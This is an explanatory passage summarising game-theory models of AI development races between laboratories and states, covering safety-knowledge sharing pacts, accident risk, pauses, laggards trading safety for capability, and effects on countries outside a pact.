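Laboratories would use the broker if its fee was lower than both the gain from a deal and the cost of arranging one themselves. Once introduced, two laboratories might deal directly to avoid the fee, so the broker would exclude any that did from future deals. Suppose there is one deal a period, each deal brings a laboratory 10 before its fee of 2, and the discount factor is 0.9. A laboratory that avoids the fee once saves 2 but loses future deals worth 72. Like a sharing pact, the scheme therefore enforces itself through repeated dealing, but it needs no threat to race.

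The pact is meant to eliminate what Kapelko calls the "Suicide Region", a range of conditions in which rivalry pushes laboratories to race even though they expect to lose by doing so. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 times as much as building the system, and the laboratory that comes second gets a quarter of the system's value. If safety knowledge builds up at a constant rate of 0.1 a year, the region disappears after 53 years, according to the formulas. If the fees raise that rate by 0.1 every year, it disappears within 9.3 years.

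The scheme depends on finding safety research that does not also make AI more capable. If half of the funded work advanced capabilities instead, the upper limit in this example would rise from 9.3 to 12.7 years, and the race would speed up in the meantime. Kapelko proves that when too much of the work has this side effect, more deals do not help.

### Accidents and timing

With the draft's values, a leader researching alone reaches the milestone after 1/(νθ), or 25 periods, on average. An open race from a gap of two would take about 23.5 periods, because the laggard sometimes catches up and two level rivals advance faster than one. The pact therefore delays the milestone by only about 1.5 periods and does not slow the leader's own research.

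The pact does much more to prevent accidents. Only one side does research, so the chance of a failure in each period is about half as high. Without discounting, the expected loss to each side before the milestone falls from 11.8 to 6.25. If one period of research in ten causes a failure, that means a drop from 4.7 failures to 2.5 on average.

Halving the number of accidents helps less if a single one could be fatal. As a rough illustration, suppose two projects contribute equally to the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Stopping one while the other continues at full speed would lower the chance to 50 per cent. In that paper's model, three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months, when a leader under a sharing pact would still be advancing at its usual pace.

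A leader freed from competition might choose to go more slowly, which could matter more than the laggard's restraint. If speed no longer affected who won the prize, the paper's three laboratories would take 55 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 12 per cent. But a pact with China would not remove competition among American companies, so Washington would also have to restrain its own firms to get most of this benefit.

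A moratorium would also stop the leader's research, removing the danger from that research while the moratorium lasts. Under a sharing pact, the leader's research remains as dangerous as before unless the leader takes more care.

Roussel and colleagues sort the possible outcomes into four cases. If both states fear catastrophe enough, each pauses whatever the other does, and if neither fears it enough, both race. Between these extremes, each may be willing to pause only if the other does, or the frontrunner may pause while the laggard races. Under their formulas, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races when the gap is 0.1 on their scale and a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good.

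An offer of technology might persuade the laggard to join such a pause, but one-for-one sharing could not supply that technology, because a leader that has stopped makes no new discoveries. The leader would have to hand over part of its existing lead instead, and after a few transfers it would have nothing left to withhold.

Abraham and colleagues also find that cooperation becomes more stable when states think the harm from rushing would outweigh the advantage of being first, although even then they may race. Roussel and colleagues see signs that this fear is growing, including polling in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. But a government may worry more about losing to China than its voters do.

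### When a laggard cuts corners

The sharing model assumes that research is equally dangerous whoever does it. *Safety Not Guaranteed* does not assume this, and lets states give up safety for capability. In its model, greater hostility never makes a state more careful. The effect of the gap between leader and laggard depends on how hostile the rivals are and how capable the laggard is.

A laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile holds back until it catches up, so the danger is lower while it stays behind. A hostile laggard that is fairly close takes risks to win and may push the leader to take more risks too. The danger falls if this laggard catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare it to a runner who is too far behind to win fairly but close enough to win by cutting a corner.

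A sharing pact works only if the laggard is capable enough to worry the leader, and it keeps that laggard behind. While the laggard does no research, it can't skip safety precautions. But if a pact between hostile states collapses, the laggard may start research from the position where recklessness is most tempting.

Sharing safety methods could sometimes increase the danger. Suppose a state counts a disaster as a loss of 100. The safer version of a system has a 5 per cent chance of causing one, and the more capable version has a 20 per cent chance. A state that values the extra capability at 10 chooses the safer version, because the other would add 15 to its expected loss. Shared safety methods then lower the more capable version's risk to 12 per cent. The state switches to that version, which now adds only 7 to its expected loss, and the chance of disaster rises from 5 to 12 per cent.

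A more hostile state that valued the capability at 20 would have used the riskier version from the start, so the same methods would lower its chance of disaster from 20 to 12 per cent. This is why Stafford and colleagues find that modest safety improvements are more likely to help when rivals are very hostile.

### People outside the pact

Stafford and Trager count only the two rivals' payoffs. Other countries would also suffer fewer accidents under a pact, but they would have no say in who reached the milestone or how the winner used it. They might lose the cheaper products and open models that competition between the United States and China now gives them.

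Stafford and Trager say that some technologies may benefit outsiders so much that a pact which reduces competition and delays progress would make the world worse off. For the most dangerous technologies, a total ban may be better than a pact. The same pact could therefore be too strict for medical AI and too permissive for a system that nobody knows how to control.

Stafford and Trager suggest that a public-spirited government or organisation could try to influence the race from outside by offering to help whichever competitor was safest. If the competitors believed the offer, they might take more care to keep the help from going to a rival, and the outsider might never have to spend anything. A threat to join the race and behave recklessly would be less convincing, because an actor that cares about safety would not want to carry it out.
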